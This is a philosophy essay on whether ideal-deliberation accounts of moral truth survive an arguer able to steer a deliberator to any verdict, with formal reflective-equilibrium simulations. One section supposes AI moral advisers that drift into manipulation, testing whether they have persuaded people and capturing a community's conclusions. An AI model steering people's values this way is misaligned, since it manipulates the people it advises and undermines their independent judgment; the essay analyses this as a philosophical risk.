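# Whether ideal-deliberation accounts of moral truth survive a controlling arguer

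## Moral truth as what ideal deliberation would endorse

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are about and what, if anything, makes them true. Moral realists think cruelty is wrong whatever anyone feels about it, much as the Earth is round whatever anyone believes. Emotivists think the sentence "cruelty is wrong" expresses a feeling and doesn't describe anything. *Ideal-deliberation accounts* are a large family of views between these positions that tie moral truth to human attitudes, though not to the attitudes people happen to have today. On these accounts, a moral claim is true because a person or group would endorse it after ideal deliberation, which might mean learning all the relevant facts, thinking clearly, getting rid of inconsistencies and hearing the best arguments.

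Deliberation usually uses arguments, and a person's conclusions may depend on which arguments she hears and in what order. Suppose a speaker could bring even an ideal deliberator to any conclusion he liked by choosing the right arguments. An ideal-deliberation account would then seem either to let him decide what is morally true or to give no answer. How serious this problem is depends first on the word "because" in the definition.

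### Making the truth and finding it

Ronald Milo's *Contractarian Constructivism* (1995) uses an example to distinguish two views of how an act's wrongness relates to the disapproval of an ideal observer, a perfectly informed and impartial judge. Suppose hedonistic utilitarianism is correct, so that an act is wrong exactly when it fails to produce the greatest available balance of pleasure over pain, and suppose an ideal observer would disapprove of exactly those acts. Two philosophers could accept all this and still disagree about what the wrongness of such an act consists in. One thinks the observer's disapproval makes the act wrong, and that without it the shortfall of pleasure would not be wrong. The other thinks the shortfall is itself the wrongness, and that the observer disapproves because she has noticed it.

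On the *constitutive reading* of an ideal-deliberation account, a moral claim is true because ideal deliberation would endorse it. On the *tracking reading*, the endorsement is at most evidence of a truth that holds independently of it. Defenders of the two readings both accept that an act is wrong if and only if an ideal observer would disapprove of it, so a list of wrong acts couldn't settle their dispute. They disagree about whether the disapproval explains the wrongness or the wrongness explains the disapproval, which is why a careful statement of the constitutive view has to say "if and only if, *and because*". Plato had Socrates raise the same issue when he asked whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, makes this distinction for theories of a person's good, where subjectivists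 claim that the right sort of desire "grounds, not merely tracks" the truth about what benefits her.

Suppose an arguer talks the observer out of her disapproval of a painful experiment. On the tracking reading, the experiment is exactly as wrong as it was before. Her verdict, like a thermometer reading, is evidence only if it would probably have been different had the facts been different. If the arguer could have won her approval whether or not the experiment was wrong, her approval is equally likely in both cases and is not evidence either way. The constitutive theorist has a worse problem than this loss of evidence, because on the constitutive view there is no further fact for the verdict to be wrong about. If listening to that arguer was a proper part of ideal deliberation, his arguments helped to make the experiment permissible.

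Even on the constitutive reading, moral truth does not follow actual opinion. A demagogue who persuades a whole country that torture is fine changes what the country believes but not the moral truth about torture. Milo calls moral facts *evidence-independent* if they hold whether or not anyone has reason to believe in them, and *stance-independent* if they hold without anyone, actual or hypothetical, having to take an attitude towards anything. His own theory is constitutive, and it makes moral facts evidence-independent but not stance-independent. For instance, ideally placed people might choose to prohibit capital punishment even though nobody has yet found a convincing argument that they would. So only persuasion inside the ideal deliberation can bear on constitutive moral truth.

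### Why anyone idealizes

Few philosophers accept the simplest account that ties value to attitudes, on which whatever a person wants is good and whatever she disapproves of is wrong. They reject it because it leaves her no way to be mistaken. A man might be devoted to the happiness of his new puppy without knowing that it is a simple robot with no inner life. If he knew, he would stop caring about it in that way. A woman might prefer a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and pay a little each time to swap her ticket for the one she prefers. She could keep swapping forever, losing money each time, and if she thought about it she would want to stop. Both are mistaken by their own standards, and neither mistake requires a value independent of their attitudes that they failed to see.

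Here lies the attraction of idealizing. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, describes a philosopher who doubts that there are attitude-independent moral facts but who also does not want to put anyone's present responses beyond criticism. Such a philosopher can say that the responses of people under certain conditions constitute what is right. Actual people often fall short of those conditions, so actual people, singly or all together, can be in error. Sobel adds a reason for making knowledge one of the conditions. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it and yet would love it, and it seems sensible to give authority to the desires she would have if she understood what her options were really like. (Sobel was answering David Enoch, who had argued in 2005 that the natural reason for idealizing is open only to those who think there is an independent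 truth to hit.)

The puppy and holiday cases differ in how much an arguer could influence the outcome. Telling the man about the robot corrects a factual mistake, and we would expect him to reach the same conclusion however he found out. The woman can make her circular preferences coherent by reversing any one of the three, and each reversal puts a different city at the top. Coherence requires her to break the circle but doesn't determine which city she ends up preferring, so something else must, and that could be a persuasive travel agent's argument.

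### Whose attitudes, and idealized how

The ideal observer comes from Roderick Firth, who proposed in 1952 that to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. According to a reference page at EPFL, the Swiss technical university, Firth required the observer to be omniscient about non-moral facts, "omnipercipient" (roughly, able to imagine all those facts vividly), disinterested, dispassionate, consistent, and otherwise normal. The observer's knowledge must exclude moral facts, because the definition would be circular if the observer already knew which acts were wrong. Actual people's attitudes don't count, and Firth admitted that a description of the ideal observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe objects that we can hardly know how such a being would react, or why its reactions should bind us, and returns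 to Adam Smith's impartial spectator. In Smith's account, people learn to see their conduct through the eyes of others, notice that actual onlookers are ill-informed or have a stake in the matter, and then imagine an onlooker with neither fault. Because this spectator develops from ordinary praise and blame, he is easier to consult than Firth's observer, and perhaps also easier to persuade.

Full-information views begin with a particular person and add knowledge. Sobel says they were inspired by John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges, on which one option is better for someone than another if she prefers it while fully acquainted with both. Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive cognitive psychotherapy, his term for confronting them repeatedly and vividly with the relevant facts. He also applied the idea to morality and proposed, as Milo reports it, that an act is right or wrong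 for an individual according to whether it fits the moral code she would want for her society if she were fully informed and rational. Because the attitudes that count are her own, two fully informed people might not share a moral code.

In his 1986 essay "Moral Realism", reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003), Peter Railton imagines a person, A, and an improved version, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of A's constitution and circumstances and no defects of instrumental reasoning. He then asks what A+ would want A to want. In Railton's example, Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make this worse, and that clear fluids would help, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton holds that facts about Lonnie's body and situation make clear fluids good for him and also explain why Lonnie-Plus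 would want them for him, so the view is not constitutive, though it looks like it is. An arguer might change Lonnie-Plus's mind without changing what Lonnie's body needs. Railton also limits this analysis to what is good for a person and treats moral rightness separately. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) argues that the account has trouble with things that are good in themselves. A man who feels nothing for music may have an idealized self who loves it, and it is hard to see why that self's wishes should matter to him.

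David Lewis's dispositional theory covers value in general. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (1999) holds that the values are exactly the things we would be disposed to value if conditions were ideal. For Lewis, to value a thing is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who wishes he did not crave cigarettes does not value smoking. The ideal condition is imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question. Who counts as "we" depends on how widely people share the disposition, and Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, points out that in the extreme case a speaker may be speaking only for himself. Lewis called his position "subjectivism with bells and whistles", but he denied that it makes whatever we think about value automatically true.

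Michael Smith (1989), writing for the same symposium as Lewis, applied the dispositional idea to rightness. He proposed that an act is right if and only if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating by certain principles of reason, such as the principle that it is desirable to relieve another person's pain when one can. The desires that count are the agent's own, but Smith expected such deliberation to lead every rational creature to the same desires. He accepted that if no such principles are valid, all judgments of rightness are strictly speaking false, unless we revise our idea of what rightness is.

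*Reflective equilibrium*, a term John Rawls introduced in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), idealizes how well a person's moral beliefs fit together more than how much the person knows. A person starts with general principles and judgments about particular cases, finds that they clash, and adjusts both until they fit. Suppose a man thinks it wrong to let a child drown in front of him to save his expensive suit, but permissible to buy such a suit when the money could have saved a distant child. He also sees no morally relevant difference between the cases. He cannot consistently keep all three convictions, so he reaches equilibrium by giving one up and revising whatever else the change disturbs. Only the judgments of the person doing the adjusting count. This method of inquiry is common ground, and a realist can use it to look for independent moral facts. It becomes an ideal-deliberation account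 only when someone adds that a moral belief is true because it belongs to a system in equilibrium. Milo notes that evidence-independence rules out this stronger claim, because the claim equates our evidence for a moral truth with the truth itself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines constructivism as the view that normative truths, insofar as there are any, do not rest on facts independent of what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. The name goes back to lectures Rawls gave in 1980. Rawls soon backed away from talk of moral truth, but Milo defends a contractarian account of it, on which lying is wrong just in case hypothetical contractors, choosing rules for their life together, would choose to prohibit it. The contractors have ordinary human desires, such as the desire to be free from pain, but no beliefs about right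 and wrong. They aren't trying to discover whether lying is wrong, since there is no such fact until they choose. Milo's theory therefore relies on the attitudes of a group and idealizes the situation in which the group chooses. Other constructivists start from a single agent. Humean constructivists such as Sharon Street derive the agent's reasons from the agent's own contingent values, while Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard derive some moral requirements from being a rational agent at all.

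*Idealizing subjectivism* is the view that a thing has intrinsic value for a particular person if and only if, and because, she would take certain evaluative attitudes towards it after some idealizing procedure. The definition doesn't specify the procedure, which might consist of full information, vivid imagination, or a very long debate among representatives of her conflicting impulses. Lewis's theory is a version of this view when "we" refers only to the speaker. The word "because" rules out the realist view that anyone with full information would simply see what is valuable. Idealizing subjectivism could still be true if all idealized agents valued the same things, provided their attitudes explained the value.

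### The controlling arguer

A deliberation's *start state* is the set of beliefs, values and habits of reasoning a person brings to it. Her *route* is whichever permitted series of arguments, facts and experiences she then follows, and her *endpoint* is the settled set of moral verdicts she reaches. A *controlling arguer* is a speaker who can find, for any verdict in some range, a permitted series of arguments that leads the deliberator to endorse it.

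"Permitted" rules out drugs and blows to the head, and on most accounts lies as well. The arguer can use only what the account in question admits into ideal deliberation. He needs a route to each verdict in the range, possibly a different one every time, and he needs to be able to find it. That is more than *path dependence*, which means only that different routes from the same start state lead to different endpoints. For example, a woman's final view of punishment might depend on whether she read the memoirs of victims before those of prisoners, even if no one could know in advance which order would produce which view.

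The implications for moral truth depend heavily on how wide a range of verdicts the arguer can produce. An arguer with total control could bring the deliberator to any verdict on any moral question, including the verdict that torturing people for amusement is admirable. An arguer with partial control could do this only for some questions. He might be able to make her conclude either that she owes distant strangers a lot or that she owes them little, but have no way to stop her from condemning torture for fun. His power would then give a constitutive theorist no reason to doubt the verdict on torture, even if it cast doubt on her verdicts about distant strangers. The definition leaves open which kind of control is possible, since that depends on the start state and on what the account permits.

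An arguer who can control the answer to each question may also be unable to control the answers to all of them together. The arguer might be able to get the man with the suit to keep any two of his three convictions, and so to endorse whichever one the arguer chose. But if ideal deliberation has to end in consistency, the arguer cannot get him to keep all three.

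## The objection from a controlling arguer, step by step

Suppose a woman is trying to decide whether to accept the tithing claim, which is that people as well off as she is ought to give a tenth of their income to strangers abroad. An arguer who knows her well can choose what she hears. The objection to a constitutive account then runs as follows.

1. The tithing claim is true for her if and only if, and because, she would endorse it at the endpoint of ideal deliberation from her start state.
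2. From her start state, at least one permitted route ends with her endorsing the tithing claim, and at least one ends with her rejecting it.
3. The arguer can find a route of either kind and take her along it.
4. Nothing except the arguer's choice settles which of these routes her ideal deliberation would follow.
5. So either the arguer's choice settles whether the tithing claim is true for her, or nothing does.

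Premise 1 applies the constitutive account to one person and one claim, and anyone who prefers the tracking reading will reject it. For Firth's observer or Milo's contractors, the start state is whatever the theory stipulates, so the theorist has more freedom to design it so that premise 2 is false. Premises 2 and 3 are about how people respond to arguments, and experiments can help test them. Premise 4 is much harder to test, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

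### Indeterminacy, capture and emptiness

The conclusion allows for two bad results, and a tempting way of avoiding them leads to a third.

*Indeterminacy* means that no endpoint is privileged. On this account, whether the tithing claim is true for her depends on whether she would endorse it, and there is no fact about whether she would, much as there may be no fact about whether a coin that nobody tossed would have landed heads. The claim is then neither true nor false for her. This result doesn't require an arguer, because Premise 2 could also hold if her endpoint depended on which of two library books was on the shelf that week. But an arguer who had actually led people with her start state to both endpoints would have shown that both routes exist.

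*Capture* means that the arguer's choice fixes the truth. If a charity hires him, the deliberator owes a tenth of her income, and if a yacht dealer hires him, she owes nothing. Her best way of finding out what she owes might therefore be to find out who hired him. Philosophers introduced idealization to leave room for moral error. Under capture, she can still be wrong about tithing, because she may fail to foresee what he will persuade her of, but he can't be wrong about what is true for her, because whatever he decides to argue for becomes true.

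A theorist who wants to avoid both results might weaken "would" to "could" and say that a claim is true if some permitted route leads the deliberator to endorse it. Nobody then has to pick a route. But the tithing claim and its denial are now both true for her, and if the arguer has total control, so is every other moral claim. This is the problem of *emptiness*, where "X is right" means only that someone could bring us to endorse X. Calling torture right would mean that a sufficiently good speaker could persuade us to endorse it. Since such a speaker could also persuade us to reject it, the claim wouldn't help anyone decide what to do.

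A repair for one of these problems may not solve another. Banning the arguer would prevent capture, for example, but it wouldn't help if the deliberator can also be led to either conclusion by what she finds on the library shelf. And someone who accepts that the exact size of our duties to strangers is indeterminate may still find it intolerable for a yacht dealer to determine it.

### If the arguer stays away

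The best first reply to the objection is that it rests on a confusion between what could happen and what would happen. A magnet can turn a compass needle in any direction, but there is still a fact about where the needle would point with no magnet nearby. Magnets are no problem for someone who defines magnetic north as the direction in which the needle would point, because she means an undisturbed needle.

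In the same way, an ideal-deliberation theorist can accept premises 2 and 3 but reject premise 4. On this reply, the route that counts is the one the woman would take if the arguer left her alone to follow her own questions at her own pace. His ability to lead her elsewhere matters no more than a surgeon's ability to rewire her brain, which nobody thinks refutes ideal-deliberation accounts.

The reply is strong because the theorist doesn't need to show that persuasion is weak or that the arguer's arguments are bad, since even an arguer with total control is harmless if he is absent. To rescue premise 4, the objector has to explain why keeping him away is impossible or wouldn't help. She might claim that ideal deliberation must include every argument, including his, or that the deliberation people actually carry out will include an adviser like him. Or she might deny that there is a single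 conclusion the woman would reach if left alone.

### Hearing every argument

Rawls built something like the first of these claims into reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that he distinguished two versions of the method. In the narrow version, a person finds principles that fit the judgments she already has and smooths out a few irregularities. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, she considers every set of principles to which her judgments might plausibly conform, "together with all relevant philosophical arguments for them". She also considers thought experiments and arguments against the principles. Rawls doubted that anyone could reach this state, but a constitutive theorist needs only the idea of it.

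If ideal deliberation includes all relevant arguments, the deliberator must consider the controlling arguer's arguments even if he is excluded. Full-information accounts have the same consequence wherever his arguments draw on facts or experiences that she would otherwise have missed.

Her initial convictions don't protect her much either. Rawls called even firm convictions "provisional fixed points" and allowed that a person's sense of justice might change radically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael DePaul defends a version of reflective equilibrium in which she might have a moral conversion after reading Marx or Nietzsche and then give her old beliefs no special weight. Catherine Elgin presumes in favour of initial convictions, but also accepts that considerations with no initial plausibility sometimes dislodge them.

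A duty to hear every argument also takes away much of the arguer's power, which is a problem for the objection. If the woman is going to hear every argument anyway, he can't win by leaving some out, the way a lawyer might by choosing which witnesses the jury hears. He may still be able to choose the order, and how much that helps him depends on how she responds to each argument.

### Order and selection in a small example

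We can measure how strongly she endorses the tithing claim on a scale from 0 (complete rejection) to 1 (complete endorsement). She starts at 0.5. Each argument moves her halfway from her current position toward 1 if it supports the claim, or toward 0 if it opposes it. There are three arguments, one for and two against.

| Order | After the first | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
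| For, against, against | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| Against, for, against | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.3125 |
| Against, against, for | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5625 |

Each row stands for two of the six possible orders, because the two arguments against can swap places. Only the two orders that end with the argument for the claim leave her above 0.5. The last argument accounts for half of her final value, the one before it for a quarter, the one before that for an eighth, and so on, so she always ends up on the final speaker's side of 0.5. Even after ninety-nine arguments against tithing, a single argument for it would leave her slightly above 0.5. She hears every argument in all six orders, so hearing them all doesn't protect her.

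Most people would say she is deliberating badly, since an argument doesn't get better by coming last. Suppose she instead takes the average of her starting value and all the targets. She then ends at (0.5 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.375 whatever the order, so an arguer who could only rearrange the three arguments would have no influence over her.

Although the order of the arguments doesn't affect her, he can still change her view by choosing which ones she hears. If he finds two further arguments for tithing, her average becomes (0.5 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 6, or about 0.58, and she changes sides. With twenty-one further arguments instead of two, he could bring her to 0.9. He could also have brought her to 0.75 without any new arguments, by hiding both arguments against the claim.

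The rule that she must hear every argument was supposed to bring the arguer back in, but for this deliberator it would defeat him if the stock of arguments is finite. The average over the whole stock is a single number, and he can't change it by selecting or rearranging arguments.

The stock of arguments may not be finite, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that objections to utilitarianism lead philosophers to propose new variants, which attract new arguments for and against, and these lead to further variants. If neither side ever runs out of arguments, she never finishes, and the theorist has to ask what value her average approaches as she goes on. The arguer can control that value by choosing how often each side's arguments appear, while still presenting every argument eventually. If he presents two arguments for tithing after each argument against it, her average approaches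 two thirds. If he reverses the ratio, it approaches one third.

The model is crude. Real arguments differ in strength, and a good one may show that an earlier one was a mistake. A careful deliberator would also count twenty rewordings of an argument as one, which would reduce the arguer's advantage. But she would need a way to tell when two arguments are the same.

The model also leaves out that some things a person hears change how she responds to everything she hears afterwards, and this may help the arguer more than any of the above. Suppose a novel with no falsehoods or bad inferences regularly turns generous readers into egoists, who later think they began to see clearly when they read it. If the woman reads it early, she will already be an egoist when she hears the case for tithing, but if she reads it late, she may have settled commitments that help her resist the novel. A constitutive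 theorist can't ask, as a realist could, whether the novel brought her closer to the truth about egoism.

### Knowing everything at once

A full-information theorist might try to avoid these problems by imagining her already in possession of all the arguments and experiences, instead of adding them one at a time, and asking what she prefers. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that it isn't clear who would be left to have the preference. In a review of Rosati's paper, Norlin (1995) describes the choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Each life develops or stifles the sensibilities one would use to judge it, and an ordinary person must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either. Rosati thought that an adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she would have no independent personality with which to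 prefer one of them.

If Rosati is right, full information removes the arguer's control over the order, but also removes whatever might have fixed the answer without him. Norlin replies that she has shown only that a fully informed adviser is difficult to imagine, and suggests that an account could use a more human standard, asking for as much as the person herself can know. That standard may bring selection back, because someone who could master any hundred of a thousand long books, but not all thousand, would know different things depending on which hundred she read.

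On Railton's account, what is good for a person is what her fully informed self would want her to want. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that this self can't want her to have a desire that would be irrational for her to have, and that we can't judge whether a desire would be rational without specifying a particular way she could acquire it. What the informed self can recommend is therefore limited by what it could reliably convey to her. So even if the informed self needed no route to its own knowledge, the account must still specify a route from that self to the ordinary person.

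### An adviser who is really there

The objector may instead set aside ideal conditions and appeal to how people actually deliberate. People deliberate with others, and they have good reason to, because others know things they don't and notice their mistakes. The same conversations also let each speaker influence the rest by choosing what to mention. Suppose a community settles its large moral questions through a long public reflection, with AI advisers that search for the best moral arguments. The advisers are part of that process, so it seems rather irrelevant to reply that they could have stayed away.

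Such an adviser could become a controlling arguer without meaning any harm. If it looks for arguments that people find convincing, and people can check a moral conclusion only by whether they are convinced, its search for good arguments may turn into a search for effective ones. An adviser that does want to manipulate people has an advantage over one that wants to protect them, because it can easily test whether it has persuaded its target, while the protector has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion. The woman could refuse to listen to anyone, but then she would also lose the help.

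This premise leads to capture only on accounts that give authority to the deliberation people actually carry out. Someone who thinks that whatever our descendants settle on after long reflection is thereby right has no defence against an adviser who guides that reflection. Firth's observer and Milo's contractors never meet the adviser, so on their accounts the adviser, like the demagogue, can mislead the whole community but cannot change what is right.

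Accounts that begin from a person's own attitudes are more exposed than Milo's. An adviser who changes what a person values this year changes the start state from which she would deliberate next year. Even if the ideal deliberation then excludes him, it begins from values that he gave her. So the rule that only persuasion inside the ideal deliberation can affect constitutive moral truth holds for Milo's account but fails for idealizing subjectivism, unless the theorist fixes the start state at some earlier date.

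### What she would conclude alone

The compass reply depends on the assumption that there is something the woman would conclude if left alone. A compass needle has a resting direction because the Earth has a magnetic field. Venus has almost no field of its own, so a needle there might stay wherever it was last nudged. The objector's remaining reply is that moral deliberation is more like the needle on Venus. Even without the arguer, chance affects which books the woman reads first and which friends she makes. Her deliberation could therefore follow a huge number of routes, and if they lead to different conclusions, the theorist needs a reason to treat one of them as the route she would follow.

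The rules of good reasoning may not supply that reason. The British philosopher Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from the motivations she already has. He also believed that what a person has reason to do is to some extent essentially indeterminate. *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason* gives this idea a qualified defence and attributes part of the indeterminacy to deliberation being guided by imagination rather than rules. For example, a woman with a free Sunday may or may not think of visiting a lonely neighbour. If she does, she may see at once that she wants to go, but no rule of reasoning required her to think of it. An arguer might therefore influence people a great deal just by suggesting such ideas at the right moment.

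The theorist could borrow stricter rules from science, such as a preference for simple theories. But if simplicity deserves weight in physics because simple theories have tended to be true, that reason doesn't apply to morality on a constitutive account, where there is no moral truth prior to deliberation for a theory to match. The theorist can still say that the woman herself cares about simplicity, but then her attitudes are the reason to follow the rule, and she may be as torn about how to deliberate as she is about tithing.

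Choosing the route that she would approve of after taking it doesn't help either. The readers of the egoist novel are glad that they read it. Whether an arguer brings her to reject tithing or to accept it, he can usually also convince her that this was the right way to think the matter through. She would then approve of whichever route she had taken.

Different routes can still lead to the same answer. If every route that remains after the arguer leaves ends with the woman condemning torture for amusement, the theorist doesn't have to choose between them, and some theorists would be satisfied if nearly all of them did. The objector therefore has to show, for each moral question, that the routes lead to different answers. Where she can show this, it follows that the question has no determinate answer. If no route is privileged, the arguer's isn't either, so the arguer's choice doesn't settle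 how much the woman owes the strangers, and there may be no definite amount that she owes.

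## Simulations of reflective equilibrium and how many endpoints they reach

Excluding the controlling arguer helps ideal-deliberation theorists only if unsteered reflection tends towards one endpoint. Reflective equilibrium is a good test case because philosophers have made it precise enough to simulate on a computer.

Suppose two women start with different moral convictions and still disagree after ideal reflection. A relativist can accept this because she never expected one truth for both of them, but Michael Smith could not, because he expected all rational creatures to converge. The objection from a controlling arguer works only if one woman could reach more than one endpoint from the same starting state. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath drew this distinction between "interpersonal" and "intrapersonal" convergence in 2010, and simulations can measure both.

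### Commitments, theory and score

Most of this work uses the model from *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021). In this model, a topic is a finite list of sentences and their negations. The simulated person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts, and her *theory* is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles. A fixed set of valid arguments determines which sentences imply which others. Her commitments may together imply a contradiction, but she never accepts both a sentence and its negation.

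Three measures, each running from 0 to 1, determine how good her overall position is. *Account* is how well the theory's implications match her commitments. *Systematicity* is how much the theory implies relative to its number of principles. *Faithfulness* is how much she has kept of the commitments she began with. Her score is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

score = αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness

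Each measure equals 1 − x², where x is a kind of error rate. For account, she gets a penalty of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each implication of the theory that she hasn't accepted. x is the total penalty divided by the number of sentences, not counting negations. For faithfulness, the penalty is 1 for each initial commitment she has dropped or reversed, and new commitments carry no penalty. For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies, so a theory with a single principle scores 1.

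She then alternates between picking the highest-scoring theory for her current commitments and picking the highest-scoring commitments for that theory. She stops when neither step changes anything, which always happens eventually because every change raises the score and there are only finitely many positions.

### One adjustment by hand

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives an example small enough to check on paper. It has four sentences:

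- Hostage: a judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages.
- Switch: a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- Bridge: a bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.
- Principle: one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone.

Principle implies two judgments about cases, Hostage and Bridge, and contradicts a third, Switch. The woman starts out accepting all three judgments and has no view on Principle. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

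If she takes Principle as her theory, it contradicts Switch (penalty 1) and she hasn't yet accepted it (penalty 0.3). So x is 1.3/4 = 0.325, and account is 0.894. She could instead use her three judgments as three principles. They fit her commitments almost perfectly, but a theory with three principles that imply only four sentences isn't very systematic.

| Position | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score |
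|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory: Principle. Commitments unchanged | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| Theory: the three judgments. Commitments unchanged | 0.994 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.909 |
| Theory: Principle. She accepts it and reverses Switch | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

She therefore adopts Principle and, in the next step, brings her commitments into line with it. After that, no further change would be an improvement. She no longer thinks, as she did at the start, that the bystander may divert the trolley, and now thinks that he may not.

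The result depends on the weights. With 0.70 for account, 0.20 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the three judgments outscore Principle in the first step, by 0.946 to 0.926. She keeps Switch, rejects Principle, and stops with a score of 0.95. The weights describe how she reasons, so changing them changes her start state, and the different result is not yet a problem for a relativist.

But she stops short of a better-scoring position. With these weights too, accepting Principle and reversing Switch would score 0.994. She never gets there because she would have to change her theory and her commitments at the same time, and changing either alone lowers the score. A constitutive theorist who adopts the model must therefore say whether moral truth lies where her reflection stops or in the position with the best score. If it lies in the position with the best score, an arguer who controls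 only the route her reflection takes has no power over the truth unless several positions tie for best.

### Two endpoints from one start

Two positions can tie for best, as in one of the examples that Beisbart and colleagues constructed. It has five commitments, a to e, and two rival principles, P and Q. P implies a, b and c but rules out d. Q implies c, d and e but rules out b. The person starts out accepting all five commitments. By symmetry, the best position built on P and the best one built on Q are equally good, so the program picks between them at random.

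This is what premise 2 of the objection requires, since the start state, the arguments and the weights are all the same. An arguer who could break the tie would decide whether she endorses b or d, but she would endorse c either way.

To find out how common such cases are, Freivogel ran the model on 13,000 randomly generated webs of arguments, each with seven sentences and their negations. He used two random sets of initial commitments for each web, for a total of 26,000 starts. He counted only full equilibria, which are endpoints with the best possible score and a theory that implies exactly what the person accepts. About half the starts (13,621) led to at least one full equilibrium. Of these, 77% (10,440) led to exactly one, and the rest led to two or more. With four other sets of weights, the share with exactly one was between 78% and 83%.

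Convergence was much rarer for people with different starting points. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and only 648 of those pairs (27%) reached the same one. Reflection still brought people closer together. Across all pairs of full equilibria, the two sets of commitments could be combined without contradiction in 7% of cases before reflection and 31% after it. Freivogel attributes this to systematicity, since few theories can imply a lot from a few principles. He accepts that more than one endpoint can be justified but denies that every position can be.

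In a further experiment, Freivogel ran the model on 30 webs, starting from every possible non-empty set of initial commitments, 2,186 for each web. In every web, each sentence was endorsed at some endpoint and rejected at another, so someone free to choose the start state could get any verdict on any sentence. But only 8 of 30,879 start states each led to endpoints that between them endorsed and rejected every sentence. In this model, then, it is close to impossible for an arguer to control all of one person's verdicts by breaking ties, but partial control is fairly common.

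These percentages describe random webs of meaningless sentences, so we can't infer from them what share of moral questions have one answer. They also leave out the half of the starting points that never led to a full equilibrium. A constitutive theorist needs to account for people in that position, who stop reflecting with a theory and commitments that don't quite match or with a score that could have been higher.

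### Ten people in separate armchairs

In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) model people who meet cases one at a time instead of surveying the whole topic at once. Each case is a string of five yes-or-no features, so there are 32 cases. A moral rule is a central case plus a tolerance for how far other cases may differ from it. For some cases, the person has an intuition to accept or reject the case. When an intuition clashes with her rule, she can move the central case, change the tolerance, drop the intuition, or postpone the case.

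Each simulated community has ten members who never talk to each other, so it can end with anywhere from one shared endpoint to ten different ones. The listed values of the model's eight parameters can be combined in 10,368 ways. When members started with different rules, communities reached close to ten endpoints on average. When members started with the same rule, communities reached fewer, but the number rose with the proportion of cases that members had intuitions about, because each clash gave them another chance to choose differently. The number stayed reliably low only when members also shared their habits for resolving clashes, their ranking of the features, the proportion of cases with intuitions, and the order of the cases.

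The runs with different rules measure how much members diverge when they start differently. Members could still reach different endpoints when they had the same rule and the same intuitions and met the cases in the same order, which matters more for the objection. Someone who moves the central case 94% of the time will occasionally do something else, and doing so early can change everything that follows. Endpoints varied more when members met the cases in different orders, and an arguer could easily choose the order.

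Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that their simplifications favour the method, so we should expect real people to do no better. I doubt that one of these simplifications does favour it. In their model, a case that someone has accepted stays accepted, and every later change of rule must be consistent with it. This guarantees that each person reaches an equilibrium, but it also makes accidental early verdicts permanent. Real people can reopen an early verdict, which might remove some of the effect of order.

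Letting people talk helps them agree. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, describe a later model by Baumgaertner and Lassiter in which members of a community announce their verdicts and treat each other's as precedents. Communities with more connections between members were more likely to settle on a single principle. This is much less encouraging for someone worried about capture than for someone worried about disagreement, because if people agree by following the same precedents, whoever sets the early ones may decide what they agree on.

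The same overview reports a proposal by the philosopher Folke Tersman to reduce disagreement by having people set aside any initial judgment that their equals dispute. Tersman admits that with fewer judgments to work from, a person's reflection is more likely to have no unique result.

### How much depends on the settings

Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the Beisbart, Betz and Brun model over a much wider range. They used four versions of the model, 36 sets of weights, 200 webs of arguments, and topics of six to nine sentences and their negations, for a total of 576,000 set-ups. Following every option whenever there was a tie produced over four million routes.

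In 58% of the set-ups, more than one position had the best score. If truth lay in the best-scoring position rather than where reflection stops, many questions would therefore stay open. The number of endpoints reachable from a single start also varied widely. With weights of 0.1 for account, 0.7 for systematicity and 0.2 for faithfulness, the original model reached nine endpoints per start on average. With the same weights, a version in which the person makes only small changes and penalties are not squared reached about one. Freivogel and Cacean conclude that no general verdict on the model's performance is possible.

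The ties are hard to interpret. Exact ties come easily when every commitment counts the same and penalties are small whole numbers or multiples of 0.3. A real person is surer of some things than of others, and if the model included this, many ties would disappear. But real topics are also far larger. Freivogel mentions a reconstruction of the case for a precautionary principle with over a hundred elements, and he expects ties to multiply as topics grow. Real people also don't give their commitments exact weights, so a near-tie may leave them as undecided as an exact one. The simulations make it plausible that some start states have several endpoints, but they don't show how many moral questions are affected.

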